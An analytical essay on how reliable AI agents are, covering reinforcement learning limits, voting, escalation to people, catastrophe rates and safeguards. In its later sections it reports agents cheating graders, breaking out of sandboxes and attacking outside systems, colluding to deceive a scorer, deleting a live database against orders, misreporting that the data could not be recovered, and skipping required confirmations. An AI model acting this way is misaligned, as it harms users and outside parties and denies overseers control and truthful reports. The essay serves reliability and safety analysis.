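Karpathy told Patel that reinforcement learning is "terrible", though he thought earlier methods were worse. A model may spend a minute on a maths problem, take several wrong turns and still reach the right answer. The training then makes every token of that attempt more likely, including the wrong turns. He called this "sucking supervision through a straw", because the model's only feedback on everything it did is one number at the end. He said a person would review the solution and work out which parts had gone well.

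The objection holds for any single attempt but is weaker over many. A wrong turn that lowers the chance of success will appear more often in failed attempts than in successful ones, so on average training will discourage it. Wen and colleagues prove a version of this for whole chains of reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning leads to a correct answer 90% of the time and faulty reasoning 30% of the time, and the model produces each half the time. With large groups of attempts, GRPO gives sound attempts an average weight of about 0.6 and faulty ones about −0.6, even though the reward depends only on the final answer.

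The proof depends on a gap between the two success rates, and that gap can be tiny when an agent already succeeds almost every time. Suppose an agent fails 1% of the time when it double-checks a file name and 1.1% when it doesn't. Telling those rates apart with reasonable confidence takes about 80,000 attempts of each kind. The noise Karpathy describes therefore matters little while an agent is learning to succeed most of the time, but becomes a serious obstacle when the remaining mistakes each cause only a small share of failures.

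Scoring each step separately would reduce the noise, but Karpathy said it is difficult to decide automatically how much credit a partial solution deserves. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* includes two methods that attempt this by giving agents more detailed feedback than a single final reward. Agents trained with either method beat their base models, but so did agents trained with the final reward alone, which suggests that a single final reward provides enough information for a good deal of learning.

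Karpathy also acknowledged that reinforcement learning can discover solutions no person would have thought of, which imitation can't do. He expected major changes to training algorithms and thought three to five more were needed.

### Failures that the reward misses

Training makes an agent better at satisfying its verifier, which may accept bad work. If 1% of a coding agent's programs contain a security hole that the tests can't detect, more training against those tests won't remove it. The agent could pass every test and still have only two nines of reliability. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) describes this kind of training as fundamentally limited to tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics and competitive programming, and proposes learning from expert demonstrations for other tasks.

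A language model can judge work that has no answer key, but the agent may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Karpathy recalled a training run in which the score suddenly became perfect. The answers began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", which the judge rated as completely correct. Developers can train the judge to reject that string, but he expected the judge to have endless other weaknesses. He thought such judges might be usable for 10 or 20 steps of training, but not for 100 or 1,000.

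The usual reward also doesn't reflect how severe a mistake is, because the verifier checks only the result. Developers can add a penalty for mistakes such as deleting a live database, but the agent has to make the mistake in training before it can learn from the penalty. If the mistake happens once in a million attempts on average, a million training attempts have only a 63% chance of including it. Developers could instead place the agent in simulated situations where the mistake is tempting, much as Kim and colleagues started their model from failed openings, but this works only for disasters someone has thought of.

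### Which nines has training supplied?

The table converts the average success rates from these experiments into nines. The row for Yue and colleagues uses the problems their model trained on, and the other rows use new problems.

| Experiment | Before | After | Nines gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues, maths | 26.1% | 42.5% | 0.11 |
| Kim and colleagues, maths with failed openings | 40.6% | 44.5% | 0.03 |
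| *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, larger model | 58.0% | 68.0% | 0.12 |
| Same study, smaller model | 63.8% | 64.6% | 0.01 |
| Zhai and colleagues, two-search questions | 36.3% | 33.5% | −0.02 |

None of these models reached its first nine on average, and none gained much more than a tenth of a nine. But they are small models with modest training budgets, so the table is weak evidence of how far a leading developer can get. Developers' own models are much more reliable, but they also have better base models, more data and better tools. Outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning.

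Averages also hide the individual tasks on which reinforcement learning works best. The model that Kim and colleagues started with solved about a third of its training problems in every one of 128 attempts, which suggests roughly two nines of reliability or better on many of them. It had learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1, a model that got much of its skill from reinforcement learning. It is reasonable to credit reinforcement learning with much of the first nine on maths and programming tasks that a model already solves sometimes and a program can check, and with some of the second nine on the easier ones.

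There is no comparable evidence for the third nine or beyond, or for office work that can't be scored automatically. Reinforcement learning is also weakest in these cases, because failures are too rare to train on or the verifier fails to detect them.

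## Can checking and redundancy supply the missing nines?

A system can fail less often than the model inside it. Telephone exchanges kept working when a processor broke because a second one took over. Engineers can similarly make an agent system more reliable without a better model, by running the agent several times, testing its results, or sending doubtful cases to a person.

Suppose an agent succeeds at a fraction p = 90% of its tasks and attempts each task three times, with independent failures. If the system adopts the majority answer, it succeeds with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), or 97.2%. If a perfect verifier instead picks out any correct result, the system fails only when all three attempts fail, so its success rate is the agent's pass@3, or 99.9%. A majority vote would need nine attempts to reach 99.9%.

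Both gains shrink quickly under less favourable assumptions. For example, half of the agent's failures might come from tasks it can never do, which make up 5% of its work, or the verifier might pass one in ten bad results.

| Three attempts by a 90% agent | Success | Nines |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, independent errors | 97.2% | 1.6 |
| Majority vote, 5% of tasks impossible for the agent | 94.2% | 1.2 |
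| Perfect verifier, independent errors | 99.9% | 3.0 |
| Perfect verifier, 5% of tasks impossible for the agent | 95.0% | 1.3 |
| Verifier that passes 10% of wrong results, independent errors | 98.8% | 1.9 |

Further retries don't make up for a verifier that accepts some wrong results, because each retry is another chance for a wrong result to be accepted. If the verifier passes every correct result and a share *f* of the wrong ones, unlimited retries bring the failure rate down only to qf/(p + qf), where *q* is 1 − p. That is 1.1% in this example, so a test that misses one error in ten adds about one nine, however many times the agent retries.

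Real agents repeat many of their failures. In the Princeton study's repeated runs, Gemini 3.5 Flash failed 20% of the time, and a second run of a failed task succeeded less than a quarter of the time. One retry with a perfect verifier would have raised its success rate to about 85%, compared with 96% if failures were independent. Kimi-K3 solved 94% of its business tasks at least once in 20 attempts, so even with a perfect verifier and 20 tries it would have reached only 1.2 nines.

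Retries also require that the system can undo an action or delay it until the check is complete. An agent that issues a refund, fails the check and starts again may pay the customer twice.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports the most impressive result from voting. Its system, MAKER, solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). MAKER made every move correctly using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering.

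MAKER gave each move to a separate call of the model. The call received the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returned one move and the new position. The system kept asking until one answer was *k* votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability *p* and all its errors are the same wrong answer, which is the worst case, the vote picks the right answer with probability

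P = 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

Suppose the model gets 99.9% of single moves right. Without voting, it would make about a thousand mistakes over the whole puzzle. Requiring a lead of two votes would give it a 35% chance of finishing without an error, and requiring a lead of three would give it a 99.9% chance. MAKER used a lead of three.

Requiring a lead of one more vote cuts failures by the same factor each time and adds about the same number of calls. Karpathy's premise that every nine takes equal work therefore holds under these conditions, but each nine takes very little work. Even at a 90% success rate per step, requiring a three-vote lead raises that rate to 99.86% and takes fewer than four calls on average.

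The cost of a task with *s* steps grows in proportion to s·ln s, only slightly faster than the number of steps. To be equally reliable, a task a thousand times longer needs a failure rate per step a thousand times lower. If each vote is right 90% of the time, the winning answer needs a lead about three votes larger to achieve this. But if each call handles many steps, the cost grows exponentially with the number of steps per call, because a vote supports the correct answer only if every step in it is right. At 99% accuracy per step, handling 100 steps per call multiplies the cost by 2.7, and handling 1,000 multiplies it by about 23,000.

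Voting alone was not enough to deal with correlated errors. The model got about 10% of answers wrong when they ran past about 700 tokens, compared with roughly 0.1% of shorter answers. MAKER therefore discarded long or badly formatted answers and asked the model again. This made little difference to the average error rate but reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong, although one step still took 18 rounds of voting.

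The puzzle suits this method unusually well. The prompt supplied the strategy, a few numbers described the whole situation, and the system could compare answers exactly. No answer affected the outside world before the vote was over. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary program can also solve the puzzle. They describe the result as a test of execution rather than insight, and leave open whether important real problems can be split into such small steps.

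*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested step-by-step voting on a different puzzle, in which two rows of checkers swap places by sliding and jumping. Most moves were easy, but the models got a few wrong more than half the time. Voting makes errors on those moves more likely. If the model is right 40% of the time, voting until one answer leads by three picks the right answer only 23% of the time, and voting until one leads by ten picks it less than 2% of the time. OpenAI's o4-mini model had trouble once there were more than 11 checkers on each side, although the puzzle with 11 on each side takes only 143 moves.

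To fix this, the system treated disagreement between several answers to the same step as a warning. It then asked the model to work out eight moves in a row, from the current position and from an earlier one, and voted on what those sequences implied. With this method, o4-mini reached 13 checkers a side. The hard moves also differed between models, so a mixed group of models might have avoided some of the errors.

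Attempts to use checking and redundancy on ordinary work have produced less evidence about reliability. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) combines several runs of a long task without relying on a simple vote. The combining model is instructed to trust what the tools returned over what the agents concluded, and to prefer one run with clear evidence to many without it. The laboratory behind MAKER has since built a network of specialist agents for developing insurance software. Cognizant's *Agentic SDLC* (2026) reports that the network cut the time to deliver one requirement from a week to hours, mainly by removing handoffs between teams. This gain in speed doesn't show how often the software was wrong.

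### Do different models make different mistakes?

Using several models instead of one makes errors only slightly more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. As models improve, voting among them may therefore become less useful as well as less necessary.

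*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models missed a question, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one of the 15 had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the right answer did not always win the vote.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent votes a panel is worth:

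n = k/(1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here *k* is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine models from seven families had an average correlation of 0.39, making them equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise that number above 2.6. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model, and more sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the loss caused by correlation.

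The task was to judge how one sentence relates to another, and the answer key was the majority opinion of 100 people. Kohli deliberately included many items that people disagreed on, so some of the shared "errors" are reasonable minority opinions. The panel would probably do better on questions with clear answers.

Accuracy on such questions has a ceiling too. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) points out that a system that selects one of its models' answers must fail whenever all of them are wrong. All 67 models failed on the same 5.2% of a standard set of maths problems, so even a perfect selector would have scored 94.8%, or 1.3 nines. That 5.2% is only 17 problems. A faulty answer key could account for some of them, and newer models may solve others. The ceiling applies to selecting whole answers, so a system that votes on separate steps could beat it by combining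 correct steps from different models.

### Can one model check another?

A checker fails when it accepts the same false claim as the model it is checking. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express the chance that two models both accept a false claim as

F = p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂))

where *p₁* and *p₂* are the rates at which each model accepts false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%. With independent errors, 0.5% get past both, a whole nine better than the stricter model alone. In their tests of 15 open-weight models, the correlation between written verdicts was about 0.25, which would let 2.1% through and reduce the gain to less than 0.4 nines. If the stricter model's errors are all shared, 5% get through and the other model adds nothing.

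Choosing a checker from another company barely helped. When Gorbett and colleagues read verdicts from the models' internal activity, the correlation between errors was 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. But both models in a pair accepted 8.9% of false claims when they came from different families, compared with 9.8% when they came from the same family, and another way of reading the activity gave a slight difference in the opposite direction. Each model's accuracy mattered more than its family. The models judged a fixed list of claims, and errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's writing.

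Some shared errors can be detected without an answer key. In an example from Gorbett and colleagues, a model that agrees both that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72 must be wrong about one of them. If two models each accept both statements, they share an error. But if both accept only the false statement, this check can't distinguish them from two models that accept only the true one.

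A checker is more useful when it has evidence that the agent's answer can't influence. Running a program, looking up a balance in a bank's records or counting the files in a folder can expose a mistake that the agent and the checker would both have made by reading. *The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL)* (Kirgis, 2025) reports that, across 2,184 recorded runs, agents were nearly twice as likely to succeed when they could check a candidate solution. Part of that difference may be because tasks with checkable answers are easier.

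### Handing uncertain cases to a person

An agent can also become more reliable by handing the tasks it is least sure about to a person. Suppose it would fail 100 of 1,000 tasks, and the 200 it hands over include 92 of those failures. It then fails 8 of the 800 it keeps, or 1% instead of 10%, which adds a nine to its reliability on the work it does alone. If the person fails 2% of the other 200, the whole system makes 12 mistakes per 1,000 tasks. If the agent had chosen the 200 at random, it would still have failed about 10% of the rest.

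The result depends on how well the agent's confidence separates successes from failures. The table shows how much work a 90% agent must hand over at different levels of separation, measured as in the Princeton study by how often the agent is more confident about a success than about a failure. Guessing gives 0.5. The table assumes that confidence follows two bell curves of the same width, one for successes and one for failures.

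| Separation | Handed over to reach 99% on the tasks it keeps | Handed over to reach 99% on all tasks, if people make no mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Not possible | 90% |
| 0.72 | 99% | 70% |
| 0.80 | 85% | 57% |
| 0.90 | 48% | 36% |
| 0.97 | 18% | 17% |

The agent in the example needs a separation of about 0.97, well above what measured agents achieve. On the cleaned airline tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 0.72, according to the Princeton group's Holistic Agent Leaderboard page *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The matching pages list 0.57 for GPT-5.2 and 0.41 for Claude 3 Haiku, whose confidence was worse than guessing. On GAIA, the leaderboard's *Benchmark* page lists 0.80 for its top-ranked agent.

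GPT-5.5 failed 20.5% of the airline tasks. Under the same bell-curve assumption, if it handed over the half it was least sure about, it would fail about 10% of the rest, a gain of 0.3 nines.

Good calibration doesn't solve this problem. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that reviews code and reports about 70% confidence in every bug it flags. Even if 70% of the flags are right, the number doesn't help anyone decide which to check. The Princeton agents also rated their confidence after finishing, which is too late if the work includes an irreversible action. A system that escalates must decide whether to do so before it takes such an action.

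Disagreement between models can also signal uncertainty. Kohli's nine models were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and right on 90.9% of those, compared with 72.0% overall. The majority vote added almost nothing to the best single model. Keeping only the unanimous verdicts would have added about half a nine, but it would have sent the other 68% of the items to people.

Scale Labs' *The Cost of Reliable AI* measures the cost of escalating cases to people. On CliniCARE-Bench, with an accuracy target of 85% and a price of $25 per human review, Claude Sonnet 5 escalated 35% of cases and cost $9.72 per case in total. GPT-5.5 escalated 33% and cost $9.81. Three Gemini models had to escalate every case, which cost about $26 per case. Escalation can therefore save more than half the cost of full review. But the target was below one nine, and the calculation caps human accuracy at 90%, so escalation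 could not have taken the system past one nine.

### The price of a nine

Suppose, as in the earlier comparison, that an attempt by the agent costs $1 and a person charges $20 for the same task. The table compares ways to raise reliability from 90% to 99%.

| Route | What it requires | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| One retry after a failed test | A trustworthy test and actions the system can undo or delay | $1.10, plus the test |
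| Majority of five attempts | Independent errors and answers the system can compare | $5 |
| Escalation with a separation of 0.90 | People who make no mistakes on the cases they receive | About $8 |
| Escalation with a separation of 0.80 | The same | About $12 |

The alternative to voting is to keep paying people until a better model arrives. The next nine takes 20 to 30 months at Tesla's pace, or 42 months at the pace implied by the two Google models in the Princeton data. Wherever the requirements hold, voting is far cheaper than waiting. An employer with 1,000 tasks a month would save $15,000 a month compared with giving every task to a person, or $300,000 to $450,000 over 20 to 30 months.

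When they don't hold, extra attempts may barely help. Tasks that an agent always fails need a better model, new information or a person who can do them.

Redundancy also improves reliability more when the model is better. If errors are independent and an answer needs a three-vote lead to win, a 90% model yields 2.9 nines and a 99% model yields 6, so one nine gained in the model becomes about three in the system. Shared errors limit this gain as well. If every attempt makes the same mistake on 1% of tasks, the system stays at two nines until someone fixes the cause.

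## Does a high success rate mean few catastrophic actions?

Retries, votes and escalation raise the share of tasks a system gets right. But an agent can complete its task and still cause the kind of disaster that made Karpathy want extra nines, such as a leak of Social Security numbers.

Let *q* be the share of tasks that fail and *L* the average loss from an ordinary failure. Let *c* be the share of tasks in which the agent takes a catastrophic action and *K* the loss when it does. The expected loss per task is then

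q·L + c·K

The table compares two agents when an ordinary failure costs $500.

| Cost of one catastrophe | Loss per task at 99% success, one catastrophe per 1,000 tasks | Loss per task at 90% success, one catastrophe per 100,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $15 | $50 |
| $100,000 | $105 | $51 |
| $1 million | $1,005 | $60 |

The agent with the higher success rate becomes the more expensive one once a catastrophe costs about 91 times as much as an ordinary failure, or $45,000 in this example. If a catastrophe costs $100,000, cutting that agent's catastrophe rate tenfold saves $90 per task, while raising its success rate from 99% to 99.9% saves $4.50.

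A success rate caps the catastrophe rate only if the grader fails every run that does severe harm. In that case *c* can't exceed *q*, so an agent with three nines of success causes at most one catastrophe per 1,000 tasks. Guaranteeing at most one per 100,000 this way takes five nines of success, though the 90% agent in the table has that catastrophe rate with only one nine of success.

### Why a better agent can do more damage

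The number of catastrophes over a period depends on four things:

N·e·a·(1 − b)

Here *N* is the number of tasks, *e* is the share of tasks in which the agent can do severe harm, *a* is the chance that it then takes the harmful action, and *b* is the share of such actions that a safeguard stops.

Better models should usually lower *a*, and to that extent success and safety improve together. For example, a model that misreads fewer file names will delete fewer wrong files, and one that follows instructions more closely will break fewer rules.

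The other terms can rise as *a* falls, because people give more work and wider permissions to an agent that has done well. Suppose a new model cuts *a* from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. Its owner then raises its workload from 1,000 to 10,000 tasks a month and extends its access so that it could do severe harm in 10% of tasks instead of 1%. Without safeguards, the old arrangement would have produced one catastrophe about every eight years, while the new one would produce one about every ten months.

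More tasks mean more incidents even if the rate per task stays the same. Waymo's paid rides grew 25-fold in two years, which is tenfold every 17 months. If an agent's use grew that fast, its catastrophe rate would have to fall tenfold, a gain of one nine, every 17 months to keep the number of catastrophes constant. That is faster than the pace Karpathy recalled at Tesla.

A more capable agent may also be better at getting past obstacles. When a weak agent lacks a password, it gives up, and the run counts as a harmless failure. A stronger agent may find another way in and finish the job, in which case crossing a boundary raises its success rate.

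*Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) discusses a proposal that agents should respond first when a service breaks and call a person only if they can't fix it. Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software failures, expects this to work in many cases. But he worries about complex outages in which the agents keep trying repairs that make matters worse, so that people arrive late and have to untangle both the original fault and the agents' changes. An agent like that could resolve 99% of outages and still be responsible for the company's worst one. This is a forecast, but the risk follows from letting agents act before anyone has looked at the problem.

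The harm from each incident can also grow. According to The Decoder, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that the consequences of cheating could get worse even if models cheat at the same rate, because more capable models may find methods that are harder to detect and do more damage when they work. In the formula for expected loss, *K* rises while *c* stays the same.

### What tests have found

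On the simulated airline tasks, Rabanser and colleagues had a language model check each full transcript for four kinds of violation: changing a booking without authorization, charging or refunding the wrong amount, skipping the identity check, and letting a customer get around the airline's policy. The newest models committed the fewest violations. Wrong amounts were the most common violation for every model, and most violations were of low or moderate severity.

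The safety score combines frequency and severity. It is one minus the share of runs with a violation times the average severity of those runs, where a low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. An agent with low-severity violations in 4% of runs therefore scores 0.99, the same as an agent with high-severity violations in 1% of runs. If a high-severity violation costs a thousand times as much as a low one, the second agent causes 250 times the losses of the first. The score is useful for tracking trends in rule-breaking, but anyone estimating losses needs frequency and severity separately, with real costs in place of the severity weights.

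In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The published rate is an average over 25 scenarios. The table combines figures from the tracker with figures from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

| Model | Runs with cheating | Nines |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 2.1 |
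| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 2.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 1.4 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 1.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% | 0.9 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 0.7 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 0.2 |

The models' rates span almost two nines. GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon differ by one nine, although Gray Swan's reports on them are dated one day apart. General progress in AI can't explain that gap, so it probably comes from differences in how the developers train their models. The individual rates are rough. Faisal's confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, which is 0.8 nines wide.

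Most cheating is far from catastrophic. Gray Swan's count includes agents that fool the scoring program, which may hurt nobody, as well as agents that cross a boundary. But harm can accompany success. In one of the examples, an agent told to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. A grader that checked only free space would have passed the agent.

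In November 2026, Anthropic reported a large drop in how often its models reach outside a sandbox, a closed environment for running an agent. Testers deliberately weakened the sandbox, and Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside it in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). That is a gain of 1.1 nines within one generation of models. Google's Pro models gained only about a quarter of a nine of task success between Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3.1. The companies and tests differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that developers can change what an agent is inclined to do faster than they can make it better at finishing tasks.

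The results for Mythos 5.2 are also evidence against a simple link between a model's ability and how often it goes out of bounds. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of a set of known software vulnerabilities and Claude Opus 5.5 rediscovered 81.3%, but they went out of bounds at about the same rate, 3.1% and 3.3% respectively.

### Success that comes from cheating

In some tests, success rates are high partly because models cheat. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models the same 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 attempts. With the basic instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the exercises on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. A buyer who compared only pass rates would have rated some models higher because they cheated.

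Under the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant failure, the average cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, a gain of 0.6 nines. Eight models still cheated successfully, and four cheated more under the stricter wording. Because each model attempted each exercise only once under each set of instructions, the results for individual models are much less certain than the average.

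Models sometimes break rules they understand, so better comprehension alone wouldn't prevent every violation. AISI counts an action as cheating if it goes outside the permitted scope of a test or if the rules explicitly prohibit it. It didn't prompt any of the models it tested to cheat. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out anyway, while Claude Mythos Preview recognized the rules but allowed itself exceptions.

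### From tests to ordinary use

A test built to provoke bad behaviour mainly measures *a*, the chance that an agent does something wrong when it has the opportunity. Most ordinary tasks offer no such opportunity. If one real task in 200 resembled Anthropic's scenarios, a 3.1% rate in the test would mean about one violation per 6,500 real tasks. The one-in-200 figure is only illustrative, and the true frequency will vary greatly between a company that lets its agent read documents and one that lets it administer servers.

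The tests could also understate how often a model misbehaves in real use. Designers can include only the situations they have thought of that might lead to misbehavior, and a model may behave better when it detects signs of a test than it would at work. Rates from these tests are more useful for comparing models than for predicting how many incidents a customer will have.

Even comparisons of cheating rates depend on who measures them and how. Kouremetis found cheating in 37.1% of passes, whereas an earlier audit by the US standards agency NIST found it in 0.3% of its records from the hacking benchmark Cybench. Some of that hundredfold gap arises because Kouremetis counted only passes while NIST counted all attempts, and the models and conditions also differed. NIST describes its figures as detections by its current tool rather than absolute claims about any model. AISI treats its rates as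 lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss cases.

User reports, by contrast, come from real work, but nobody knows how many tasks lie behind them. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 unverified public reports of misbehaving agents. A language model sorted them by type and severity, classing 17.2% as destructive actions and 3.4% (121 reports) as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Almost 80% involved negligible harm or a loss the user could recover. The severe share is probably lower among all mistakes than among these reports, because people are more likely to post about a deleted database than about a deleted comment.

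### Three incidents

The best-known case of an agent destroying data happened in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit. He had told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but it deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives and more than a thousand companies. The agent then told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he was able to restore it.

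Rabanser and colleagues cite the case as an example of a capable agent failing in use. The agent disobeyed a clear order, but that order was the only protection for the database, since nothing in the software prevented the agent from deleting live data while it worked on the app. Replit's chief executive later promised to separate the databases developers experiment on from the ones their customers use. That change would have protected Lemkin's records from an equally disobedient agent.

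In other cases the agent acted on false information. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four occasions when Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during hacking tests. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. As is standard in such tests, the models were running without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic includes in its released models. An agent that believed its instructions would have seen breaking in as its assigned task, so better performance could have meant more harm. The missing safeguard was network isolation verified before the test began.

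The measured rate of such incidents depends on the denominator. Anthropic found the first three in a scan of about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude might have reached the internet, a rate of one in 47,000. That scan missed the fourth. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found the same four and no others as serious, a rate of one in 120 million. The two rates differ by 3.4 nines. Claude had no chance to reach an outside system in most of the 481 million transcripts, and the 141,000 were only possible cases. The right denominator is the number of runs that the error actually connected to the internet, which could be far smaller than 141,000.

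The third incident happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on a hacking challenge, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). The agents were supposed to work offline and separately, but Faisal reports that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer, and that agents left their sandbox and attacked the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed its models' role five days later.

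The test had isolation in place, but it failed, and evidently nothing stopped the test when agents that should have been alone began to communicate. A weaker model would probably have failed the challenge and stayed where it was. Hochstein concludes that the agents pursued their goal in ways no reasonable colleague would have, which makes their worst behaviour hard to predict from their usual behaviour.

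After incidents like these in hacking tests, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September. The model was the company's most capable yet, but Anthropic attributes the change to increased uncertainty after the incidents, not to the model's greater ability.

### Cutting harm without a better model

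Employers can limit severe harm without changing the agent's success rate. The table shows the effect of each safeguard on its own for the 99% agent from the start of the section, which causes one catastrophe per 1,000 tasks, at a cost of $100,000 each. The percentages are illustrative assumptions.

| Safeguard | Assumption | Expected catastrophe loss per task | Equivalent nines |
|---|---|---|---|
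| None | | $100 | |
| Narrow permissions | 95% of tasks run without the power to do severe harm | $5 | 1.3 |
| Backups | Restoring works 99% of the time and costs $2,000 | $3 | 1.5 |
| Staged changes | Each change reaches 1% of customers first, where staff catch 90% of disasters | $11 | 1.0 |
| Confirmation of irreversible actions | A person stops 80% of the harmful ones | $20 | 0.7 |

If narrow permissions and backups fail independently, using both would cut the loss to about 15 cents. The 99% agent would then cost $5.15 per task instead of $105. The 90% agent would still cost about $50, so the more successful agent would again be the better choice.

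None of these measures requires a training run, and the first steps may take a team days rather than years. In the formula for the number of catastrophes, permissions reduce *e* and confirmation increases *b*. Backups and staging reduce the damage from each mistake without changing the number of mistakes.

Each safeguard has gaps. Narrow permissions lower the success rate on tasks that need the permissions the agent lacks, unless a person does those tasks. Backups don't help if the agent can delete them too, and they can't recall an email or make leaked data secret again. Staging catches only harm that appears quickly, so a security hole could go unnoticed through every stage.

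Confirmation works only if the agent can't skip it. In another case that Rabanser and colleagues cite, OpenAI's Operator agent bought a dozen eggs for about $31 without the user confirmation it was supposed to get. The damage was trivial, but it wouldn't be if a system for bank transfers had the same gap. Ordinary software should therefore hold the action until a person approves it, rather than relying on the agent to ask. Someone who has to approve every action will soon approve them without reading, which is a reason to reserve confirmation for actions that can't be undone.

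These safeguards may also weaken as models improve. A sandbox that contains one model may not contain its successor, so an employer who measured *b* last year can't assume it has the same value now. Removing a power is more reliable than guarding it, because an agent can't misuse a bank account if it neither has nor can get the credentials to open it.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats reversible and irreversible threats separately, and it distinguishes monitoring after the event from measures that block an action, such as sandboxes and reviews of code changes. The two distinctions are related because monitoring that raises an alarm an hour later can limit the damage from a bad edit but can't undo a data leak.

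### Which rate limits autonomy?

The answer depends on whether the harm spreads beyond what the agent's employer can undo. The employer can undo nearly everything when the agent edits unreleased code, drafts documents or makes bookings that a customer can cancel. Under the break-even rule, the ordinary failure rate then determines whether unsupervised work pays, and one or two nines may be enough.

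The catastrophe rate matters more when the harm reaches people outside the company. Restoring backups or restarting its own systems won't undo a leak of other people's private data or an agent's break-in at another firm. Karpathy's example of leaked Social Security numbers is this kind of harm. His demand for many nines is reasonable for work that carries such risks, but benchmark success rates and METR's time horizons don't measure how close agents are to meeting it.

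That also weakens the link between his premise and a long wait. His premise that each nine takes equal work was about improving a system until it works. Some nines of protection against catastrophe come from removing a permission or separating two databases, which takes far less work than another nine of task success. Others, such as never writing a subtle security hole into production code, may take more work, because no permission setting can separate safe code from dangerous code.

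Most jobs contain both kinds of action, so Karpathy's autonomy slider can have a different setting for each. An agent might read files and run tests unsupervised, release changes to a few customers at a time, and ask a person before deleting anything it can't restore.

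## How can a very low failure rate be demonstrated?

Someone has to show that an agent rarely does serious damage before an employer lets it act alone on that basis. A clean record is weaker evidence than it looks, because an agent that fails once in 1,000 tasks on average still has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 tasks without a failure.

If runs are independent and the failure rate is *q*, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − q)^n. Statisticians usually ask for 95% confidence, which here means that an agent worse than the claimed limit would have had less than a 5% chance of such a record. Setting (1 − q)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for *n* gives

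n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − q) ≈ 3/q

After *n* runs without a failure, the failure rate *q* is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. This approximation, called the rule of three, works because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − *q*) is close to −*q* when *q* is small.

| Success rate to show | Clean runs needed | Cost at $1 a run | Cost at $100 a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 300 | $300 | $30,000 |
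| 99.9% | 3,000 | $3,000 | $300,000 |
| 99.99% | 30,000 | $30,000 | $3 million |
| 99.999% | 300,000 | $300,000 | $30 million |

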